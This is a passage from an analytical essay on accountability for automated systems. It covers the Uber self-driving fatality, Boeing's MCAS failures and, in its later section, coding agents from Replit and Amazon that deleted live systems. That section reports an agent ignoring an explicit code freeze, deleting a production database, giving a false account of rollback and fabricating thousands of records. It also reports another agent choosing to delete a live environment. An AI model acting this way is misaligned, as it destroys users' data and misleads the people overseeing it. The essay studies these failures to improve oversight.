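Arizona required very little of Uber. An executive order of August 2015 allowed automated cars on public roads as long as somebody, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. A second order, dated 1 March 2018, required companies testing with a person inside to follow existing federal and state law. Only companies testing empty cars had to send the state a written statement, and the state had no process for checking its accuracy. Uber always had someone in the driver's seat, such as Vasquez, so it filed nothing.

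Uber's own rules were stricter. Safety drivers had to monitor the road and the software, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and intervene to avoid collisions. Uber banned them from using phones. It also limited the tests to 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain and heavy snow.

The car could check one of these limits very well. Its software would start only on a route that Uber had mapped, and it continually compared the car's surroundings with the map. Before the car left the mapped area, the software warned the driver to take over, and it slowed the car if she did not. This was built-in authorisation for where the car could drive. The software also switched off if the driver unfastened her seat belt. But Uber left the driver to judge the weather, and nothing in the car checked whether she was paying attention. A camera recorded her, but supervisors rarely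 watched the recordings.

Permission to run the car on a public road therefore depended on human supervision, but the car could not detect whether anyone was supervising it. This closely fits the first steps of the argument about external authority, since the car behaved the same with an inattentive driver as it would have with an attentive one. A gate that slowed the car whenever the driver looked away for several seconds would probably have acted well before Herzberg came into view. Even a warning might have been enough, because when the software alerted Vasquez about 19 minutes before the crash that it was disengaging, she took the wheel three seconds later.

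But much of what went wrong had nothing to do with authority. The car was on an approved route and below the speed limit, so a gate that checked only those conditions would have let it continue. It also would not have corrected the software's wrong predictions about where Herzberg was going.

Uber also held its drivers accountable after the fact. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used camera recordings to identify 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule, then dismissed nine and retrained nine. But it checked the recordings infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. A driver whom nobody had reported had little reason to expect dismissal.

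A colleague in the next seat might have deterred her more. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and the other to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, because a new tablet had made note-taking simpler and the change let Uber run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

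### How long the answers took

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. A week later, on 26 March 2018, Arizona's governor told the state's transport department to suspend Uber's testing there. According to another Fortune article (2019), Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and so avoided a civil trial over their claim. It closed its Tempe operation in May and laid Vasquez off.

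Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. By then it had changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It had removed the one-second pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the software brake hard even when this could only reduce the force of a collision. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it took jaywalking into account. Uber put a second employee back in each car and set up a separate safety department. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

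Uber could probably have taken effective precautions before the crash at a reasonable cost. In its own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing the pause, although it had shown this only at speeds up to 25 mph. It had disabled Volvo's braking because of a radar conflict that its engineers later solved within nine months. Keeping the second employee or watching more of the recordings would have cost even less.

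The criminal process moved far more slowly. The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019, almost a year after the crash, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but her letter gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, since the video of the crash probably gave an inaccurate picture.

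The NTSB adopted its report on 19 November 2019, 20 months after the crash. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, when she was probably impaired by drugs. The NTSB can question a company and publish its judgement, but it does not assign legal fault, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. In Bovens's terms, it is a forum that must leave others to impose most of the consequences.

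Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reported that the charge carried at least a year in prison. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

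Uber made its main safety changes before any prosecutor reached a decision. The death, the suspension, Uber's reviews and its meetings with investigators had already given it reasons to change and advice on how to do so. The threat of prosecution may have added to the pressure, but the conviction came too late to influence those changes.

Members of the task force behind Pennsylvania's July 2018 testing guidance told the NTSB that the events in Tempe had significantly influenced it. Under the guidance, a company that wanted a permit to test above 25 mph had to put a second employee in the front of the car or give a lone driver extra training. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so. Arizona, where Herzberg died, had not changed its requirements by November 2019, so other companies could still test there just as Uber had. Federal regulators asked developers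 only for voluntary safety reports. They had received 16 by then, while 62 developers held testing permits in California, where a permit was compulsory.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator can similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the moral and legal blame, despite having had limited control.

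One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded to a stall by raising the nose when they should have lowered it. American news coverage focused more on the pilots than on the sensors, which Airbus knew could ice up and had begun replacing, though not yet on that plane. Pilots who spend most of a flight monitoring an autopilot also lose practice at flying by hand. She points out that US regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do.

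Elish does not think that every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects crumple zones to form mainly immediately after highly publicised accidents, and Tempe fits that pattern. Soon after the crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault", and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

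The criminal outcome also fits. Uber had disabled the factory braking, removed the second employee and seldom checked its recordings, but only Vasquez faced charges. (Amazon has since blamed "user error" for an outage involving one of its coding agents.)

But Elish defines the moral crumple zone in terms of limited control, which fits this case less well. At Three Mile Island, another of her examples, the operators of a failing nuclear reactor had no direct reading of a crucial water level. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and could take control instantly by braking or steering. When the police returned four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, although the video had made the street look very dark.

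Vasquez's control was also limited because people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as failures become rarer, a problem known as automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. This helps explain why her gaze wandered, but watching a television show is harder to excuse, since she could have decided not to before setting off. The NTSB reasonably describes her behaviour as both deliberate distraction and a typical effect of complacency.

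The technology's reputation also soon suffered. The NTSB criticised the software in detail, and Uber rewrote much of it. The term "moral crumple zone" therefore fits the early public reaction and the prosecution better than it fits the investigation.

Vasquez deserved some blame, because she neglected a duty she knew she had, and doing it would probably have saved Herzberg's life. But Volvo's braking would probably have saved Herzberg too, and a second employee might have. Uber's managers and engineers had left out those precautions, and Vasquez's failure doesn't excuse them. Punishing her did nothing to make the system safer. If Uber had hired a more careful driver, the car would still have depended on one person's unbroken attention.

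### Who answers for a self-driving car now

In 2025 and 2026, who is held responsible for a crash depends largely on whether the car still has a human driver. With driver assistance, the human must watch the road even while the car steers and brakes, but the manufacturer may share the liability. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon. The car was using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, and the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. Civil product liability allowed the jury to divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer, which the criminal case in Arizona did not do.

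When nobody is at the wheel of a car, police have no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they observe an alleged traffic violation. *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), sets out the procedure. The officer can leave the notice in the car or hand it to the manufacturer's representative at the scene. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the driving as a danger to others. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit for driverless testing or commercial operation.

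The DMV then investigates and decides what the manufacturer must fix. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to a DMV statement that The Washington Times (2026) reported. The notice itself carries no fine, as the motoring site Wheelfront points out, so a large company may feel little pressure until its permit is at risk.

A notice comes after a violation, but most violations injure nobody, so the DMV may learn of a fault before it kills someone. This works only for faults that cause traffic violations an officer sees. An officer following Uber's car in Tempe would have seen it stay in its lane, just below the speed limit, until it hit Herzberg.

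## The Boeing 737 MAX and what investigation prevented

When an airliner crashes, investigators recover its flight recorders, work out what happened and recommend changes. The aviation regulator can then issue an airworthiness directive, an order that every operator of that type of aircraft must obey. It may require a new part, new software or a new procedure. In the United States, the NTSB, which also investigated the crash in Tempe, investigates airliner crashes and recommends changes but cannot order them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs and issues the directives.

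The arrangement has a good record. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95 per cent over 20 years. Investigation explains only part of this, since airlines also learned to study data from ordinary flights and fix hazards before they caused a crash. But investigating one accident can lead to a change in every aircraft of the type, including thousands that have never had a problem. This is the strongest reply to the claim that accountability after harm does not prevent harm.

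In 2013, the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery fires, before anyone had died. The NTSB's inquiry, which ended in November 2014, found inadequate testing, lax FAA oversight and flawed technical assumptions. Boeing redesigned the battery installation, but the wider problems persisted. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report, found much the same failings in Boeing's next airliner, which the FAA certified in March 2017. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is severe on both Boeing and the FAA. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and the FAA already knew roughly what had caused the first crash before the second.

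### A function that relied on one sensor

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position on the wing, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. If the nose rises too far, the wings can stall, losing much of their lift. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

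MCAS activated when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, passed a threshold that depended on speed and altitude. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down during a normal climb.

MCAS would also keep pushing the nose down, for up to 10 seconds at a time. The pilots could stop and reverse each push with switches that moved the stabiliser electrically, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To end the cycle, they had to flip two cutout switches, which cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and then move it by hand.

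In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, after flight tests showed handling problems near a stall at low speed, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Engineers call this range the system's "authority", although the word here refers to what the system is able to do. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed, even though each mistaken activation could now move the stabiliser about four times as far.

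Several Boeing employees saw the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble countering repeated activations, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue. The answer was that they probably were not, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Pilots on both aircraft that later crashed did this. The chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, told the committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

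### What Boeing told the FAA and the pilots

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Boeing paid employees known as authorised representatives to check, on the agency's behalf, whether designs met FAA requirements. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

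The committee documented four cases in which these representatives failed to act in the FAA's interests. The most serious concerned a simulator test in 2012. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds to a stabiliser moving by itself. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives knew about it. The rules did not require them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

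Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. According to the minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". Those present decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed.

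On 30 March 2016, within hours of approving the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed learned about the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the engineers responsible for certification had not heard about the changes either, although FAA staff who took part in test flights had, according to Courthouse News.

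The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots whenever its two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, so it was missing from more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, postponed the repair until 2020 and did not tell the airlines.

Unlike Uber's test car, the MAX had to pass a demanding FAA check before it could carry the public, so the FAA had a chance to prevent the harm. But its certification engineers assessed an earlier, weaker version of MCAS, and nothing on board checked whether the sensor's reading was plausible. MCAS also never exceeded the limits Boeing had set for it, so a gate that checked only whether it had authority to move the stabiliser would have allowed every command, including those on the flights that crashed. Comparing the reading with that of the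 second sensor already on board would have stopped MCAS.

### From the first crash to the second

The first opportunity to learn lasted less than a day. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Bali fitted a replacement sensor to one of the airline's MAX aircraft. On the flight to Jakarta later that day, a false reading from the sensor caused MCAS to start pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely. The captain listed several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

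The next morning, the same aircraft took off with a new crew as Lion Air flight 610. The crew fought more than 20 MCAS activations before the plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Investigators had evidence of a faulty sensor within about a week. On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. Both instructed pilots to follow the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, which ends with the cutout switches. Neither mentioned MCAS, although the FAA had included the name in a draft and then deleted it. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that the agency wanted crews to recognise a runaway stabiliser, not to spend time troubleshooting a system missing from their manuals. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of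 the US Air Force, replied that the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so the directive left pilots without an adequate picture of what was happening. Most pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after 10 November, when Boeing described it in a message to airlines that had asked for more information.

The FAA then estimated the danger of leaving the software unchanged. It completed the analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal, and predicted about 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The House committee made the analysis public at a hearing a year later.

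That prediction is a weaker case for grounding the MAX than it sounds, because it covered the lifetime of 4,800 aircraft. Only a few hundred were flying yet, and the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, the period the committee gives, 15.4 crashes is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. At that rate, 400 aircraft flying for the eight months until July would have had roughly a 3 per cent chance of another fatal crash. (Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives a lifetime of about 45 years, which would lower the chance to 2 per cent.) Many people would still find that risk too high for a passenger aircraft, but it makes the FAA's decision easier to understand.

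The problem was the FAA's assumption, reported in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 seconds. Of the two Lion Air crews that had faced the fault, one had crashed and the other had needed help from a third pilot. If half of all crews failed, and the estimate rose in proportion, the same calculation would give 1.4 expected crashes by July. The fleet's short history also suggested a much higher risk, since it had flown fewer than 350 aircraft-years before losing its first aircraft. One crash is weak evidence, and the directive should have improved later crews' chances, but neither point justifies so much confidence in the pilots.

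On 17 December Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign, and said this broke no rule. In January the FAA began its own review of MCAS, the first time it had examined the system in detail. A draft dated 8 February found no violation by Boeing. Six days later Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed two leaders of the House committee, and the FAA described the crash as a "one-off". That view had some basis, because Lion Air had a poor safety record and the replacement sensor was defective. But Dickson later acknowledged that the FAA had known about MCAS's role, and had decided by the time of the November directive that the software needed a design change. Meanwhile Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387.

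On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The crew used the cutout switches, as the directive required, but they could not turn the stabiliser by hand at that speed, and they appear to have switched the power back on. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. The next day the FAA said it had no data to justify action. China grounded its MAX fleet that day, the European Union and Canada followed, and the FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

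### What accountability changed afterwards

The grounding had the most immediate effect because it stopped the aircraft from flying. It lasted 20 months in the United States, during which Boeing rewrote MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and does not activate if their readings disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and it can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had worked for years to avoid.

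The comparison between sensors is a built-in check that resulted from the inquiries into two crashes. Nobody has traced another fatal crash to MCAS since the MAX returned to service, and Boeing had built more than 2,500 of the aircraft by October 2026. The redesign will prevent about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if the FAA's estimate was right, and more if the estimate was too optimistic about pilots.

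Other inquiries went beyond MCAS to examine how the FAA approves aircraft. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA before the crash investigations finished. The agency's chairman said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", partly because they faced several alarms at once.

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA full information about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots. Boeing could no longer lawfully describe such a system as a small addition to an old one.

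Republicans on the House committee were less critical of the FAA. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves Graves Statement*, two of them said that the agency had followed its certification process, but that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate the assumptions behind their decisions. The Democratic staff agreed that the aircraft had complied with the rules, but argued that the rules were defective if such an aircraft could crash twice in five months. Investigators who looked only for violations would have found nothing to correct, as the FAA's own draft review had shown.

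The criminal case had much less influence on the aircraft. In January 2021, two months after the FAA had cleared the MAX to fly, federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA officials who set pilot training. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance programme and paid about $2.5 billion, compared with the roughly $20 billion that the grounding cost it directly. Most of the $2.5 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and $244 million was a penalty. In March 2022, a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only person to stand trial.

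In January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement expired, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms, and in 2025 the government agreed to drop the case in return for a further $1.1 billion in payments and investment. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that the judge dismissed the charge that November, although he disagreed with the decision. Civil courts are still awarding damages, including in an August 2026 verdict described in Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

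The panel had nothing to do with MCAS, and its failure suggests that the prosecution had not fixed Boeing's wider quality problems. But this time the FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day, although nobody had died. A missing panel is easier to understand than faulty software, and airlines could inspect the panels on other aircraft fairly quickly, but the memory of 2019 probably made the decision easier too.

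### When looking back prevents the next crash

Investigation stopped MCAS from causing a third crash but not a second. The difference depended on whether evidence survived, whether the people judging it were independent, and whether someone had the power and time to force a design change before the fault caused another crash.

Flight recorders are built to survive a crash, and within days their data pointed towards the sensor and MCAS. But they do not record what a manufacturer knew beforehand. The 2012 simulator result stayed in Boeing's files, so the FAA could not use it to correct its assumption about pilots. The incomplete log from the flight of 28 October left out a fact that might have saved the next crew.

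The lack of independence was a more serious problem. Indonesia's investigators had played no part in approving the MAX, but their report took a year, and the decision about whether to keep the aircraft flying could not wait. That decision fell to the FAA, which had certified the MAX and relied on Boeing to explain how MCAS worked. The Senate Commerce Committee found that even after the second crash, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX return to service.

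The FAA had all the legal power it needed. Nine days after the first crash, it used that power to tell pilots what to do if MCAS failed, but it let airlines keep flying with that software. An independent body with the same evidence but without that power, such as the NTSB, could not have overruled the FAA.

Time was short partly because of that choice. Boeing could not have redesigned and tested MCAS in 132 days, but a grounding does not have to wait for a redesign or even for the investigation to finish. It prevents another accident while that work continues. The FAA ordered a grounding within three days of an accident in 2019 and within one day in 2024. Uber also stopped its test cars before changing their software.

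Investigation is therefore most likely to prevent a repeat when someone can quickly halt every copy of a system and is willing to do so before the cause is certain. Regulators can do this with airliners because they know where each one is and who operates it. It would be much harder with software agents that many firms run on their own computers, or with a fault that spreads among agents within minutes, as the fake proofs did at Google DeepMind.

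## The Replit and Amazon coding agents that deleted live systems

Coding agents write software and run commands on the computers that hold it. They are harder to halt after an accident than airliners are. The damage an agent can do depends largely on whether it can reach production, the live system that customers use, or only a development copy where engineers build and test.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's production database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing without human approval. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier saved state would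 not work, but he recovered the data anyway.

The facts of the Amazon incident are less certain. In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer in one region in mainland China. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, use this tool to track their spending. Medsker and Virmani (2026) write in *The accountability vacuum* that Amazon had assigned its own coding agent, Kiro, to fix a defect in the tool. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

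Amazon replied that the interruption was "brief" and resulted from "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. In its statement, Amazon did not say how long the interruption lasted or whether Kiro deleted anything. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company. The account of what Kiro did comes mainly from anonymous employees.

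| | Replit's agent | Amazon's Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Change nothing without approval, with eleven warnings in capital letters | Fix a defect; no reported ban on deleting anything |
| Permissions | Direct access to the live database | An engineer's role with "broader permissions than expected" |
| Who could have interrupted | Lemkin, but the agent could run commands without his approval | The engineers, if Kiro asked them first, as it does by default; Amazon has not said whether it did |
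| Changes afterwards | Separate live and development databases, easier restoring, a planning-only mode | Mandatory peer review for production access, and other safeguards that Amazon has not described |

### Telling an agent not to, and making it unable to

Lemkin's freeze existed only as text sent to the model, not to the database. Before running a command, a database checks which operations the sender's credential allows. Replit's agent had access that allowed deletion, so the database carried out the command as it would have for an administrator deleting old records. If the agent's credential had allowed only reading, the same command would have produced an error, however the agent had interpreted the freeze.

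SaaStr writes that enforcing a true freeze "was simply impossible within Replit's architecture". Lemkin also did not know that the app used a single database for testing and live data, so he had less protection than he thought. Medsker and Virmani call the freeze "architectural" at one point, but later in the article they describe it more accurately as an instruction that the agent overrode. Vaid's experiments showed that instructions do influence agents, but an agent can delete a database by disobeying just once.

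Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". That weekend the company began giving apps separate development and production databases, a feature still in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The company now protects the data by limiting the agent's credentials instead of ordering it not to touch the data.

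Users can still lose data under the new arrangement. When a user publishes an app, Replit makes the same structural changes to the live database that the agent made to the development one, so if the agent removed a column, the live data in that column is deleted. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. But many of its customers can't read database code, and they may approve a change with no more understanding than Romanchuk and Bondar's overloaded reviewer. Some apps also use another company's database and store the connection details where the agent can read them. Replit's restriction covers its own production databases, so it may not protect these outside ones.

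Separate databases also do not enforce a code freeze. SaaStr welcomed the planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss an app without changing it, but doubted that it was a real freeze.

### Amazon's "user error"

An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the incident was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". That explanation has considerable merit. A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Somebody at Amazon gave this role too many permissions, and a narrower role would have blocked the deletion whether a person or a program attempted it.

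Medsker and Virmani treat Amazon's explanation as an attempt to shift blame. Yet they also ask that incident reports stop attributing harm to "autonomous behavior" and instead name the human decisions that set the agent's permissions, which is roughly what Amazon did. They go too far in saying that no human could have prevented the failure. Perhaps nobody could have stopped the deletion once it began, but whoever set up the role could have prevented it weeks earlier.

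Over-broad permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why it happened. Amazon says the same problem could arise "with any developer tool (AI powered or not)". Any tool can be given too much access, but tools differ in how likely they are to use it to delete a live environment. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody has written a command to do so, and most engineers would hesitate to remove a live service to fix a defect in it. If the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro chose deletion from many possible repairs. An agent's choice depends on its training, its instructions and the design of the product, and Amazon is responsible for the design.

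Amazon's account also does not explain why Kiro's requests for authorisation failed to stop the deletion. Amazon says that Kiro makes these requests before taking any action unless the user configures it otherwise. They are a separate control from the role's permissions, so the broad role does not explain the failure. An engineer may have approved the deletion, in which case "user error" describes it fairly well, or somebody may have switched the requests off. The newspaper's sources said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, which makes the second possibility more likely.

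The "user" worked for Amazon and was using Amazon's agent on Amazon's cloud. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company had set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use Kiro every week. Calling the incident user error therefore does not move responsibility outside the company. It mainly protects the reputation of a product that Amazon sells, much as a moral crumple zone does, although Amazon has not announced any penalty for the engineer. The available evidence suggests that an access mistake let the agent's bad choice take effect, and that correcting either would probably have prevented the outage.

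Three months later, Amazon gave a better explanation of a different problem, one that covered the missing limit in its systems as well as an engineer's mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. Another Fortune (2026) article said that an internal document had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, before the reference was deleted. In its public statement, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its own systems had let this user error have "broader impact than it should have".

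### The accountability vacuum

Medsker and Virmani use the two deletions to illustrate what they call the accountability vacuum. They define it as a condition in which an AI system's capacity for consequential action has outpaced both the means of attributing responsibility and the means of remedying harm. They give three causes:

- **Distributed causation:** no single person or firm controlled every link between the training of the model and the harm.
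- **Execution velocity:** the system acts faster than people can intervene.
- **Normative lacunae:** laws and ethical norms written for human decisions, made one after another, do not fit the ways these systems fail.

Speed fits the Replit case best. The agent itself wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds". (In the Amazon case, 13 hours is how long the service was reportedly down, and nobody has published how long the deletion took.)

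Distributed causation fits these incidents less well. Several parties contributed to each one, but they were not hard to identify. Within days Masad had acknowledged that Replit's agent should never have been able to delete live data, and Amazon traced its outage to a particular role. It is much harder to establish why the agents acted as they did. When questioned, Replit's agent generated the explanation that it had "panicked" after its queries returned nothing, but an explanation generated afterwards is weak evidence of what happened. Medsker and Virmani sensibly want logs that record each command and the data involved as the agent acts.

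They also say the agent obstructed its own accountability by lying about the rollback. The evidence that it lied is mixed. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may simply have been wrong. But Medsker and Virmani report that it also created more than 4,000 fake user records, which is a good reason to distrust anything it said. The Stack was more critical of Lemkin for believing the agent, and called the episode "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup". Lemkin himself told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

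The two incidents provide little evidence about the supposed gaps in the law, because neither seems to have led to a legal claim. Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, in a post that NDTV reproduced. Amazon said that no customer had asked about its service interruption.

### What a human approver needs

The usual remedy for an agent's mistakes is to have a person approve its actions. Medsker and Virmani argue that firms often use this step as a "liability shield", since a company that required an approval can blame whoever gave it. They set three requirements for genuine oversight. The approver must know what the agent proposes, why, what data it used and whether the action is reversible, and must have enough time to assess this before the action takes effect. The approver's power to refuse must also be built into the system, not only stated in a policy.

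*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. An advisory review can record a rejection and still leave the agent able to go ahead, whereas an effective gate enforces the decision at the point of execution. Lemkin had refused permission repeatedly and emphatically, but his refusals were only advisory.

Amazon's new peer review probably does better on the power to refuse, provided that an engineer cannot reach production without it. It may do worse on information, because Amazon describes it as a review of production access, and approving access is different from approving an action. A colleague might reasonably approve access to fix a defect without knowing that the agent would try to delete the whole environment. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a "peer". Medsker and Virmani say that Amazon already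 had a two-person approval rule for human engineers but had never extended it to what an agent might decide to do.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In Medsker and Virmani's third case, accountability worked. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, incorrect guidance about bereavement fares. He relied on it, and the airline refused to honour it. Before the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" for which it was not responsible. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument, held that a company is liable for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt C$812.

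Air Canada's defence shows the confusion that Medsker and Virmani attribute to the word "autonomous" much more clearly than Amazon's does. Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without a prompt at each step. Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant call a rational being autonomous when it can govern itself by moral principles that it endorses. According to Medsker and Virmani, the chatbot could be answerable in the airline's place only if it were autonomous in the philosophers' sense, and no current system is.

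*Authority Outside the Machine* identifies four conditions that made accountability work in the case: the harm was discrete, the victim was identifiable, a single chain of causes led to the harm, and a competent forum was available. It adds that these conditions "rarely" coincide. That seems too pessimistic about ordinary consumer disputes, since the conditions will usually coincide when a company's chatbot misleads a customer about a price and a small-claims tribunal is available. The claim is more plausible for an outage in which thousands of customers each lose a little time.

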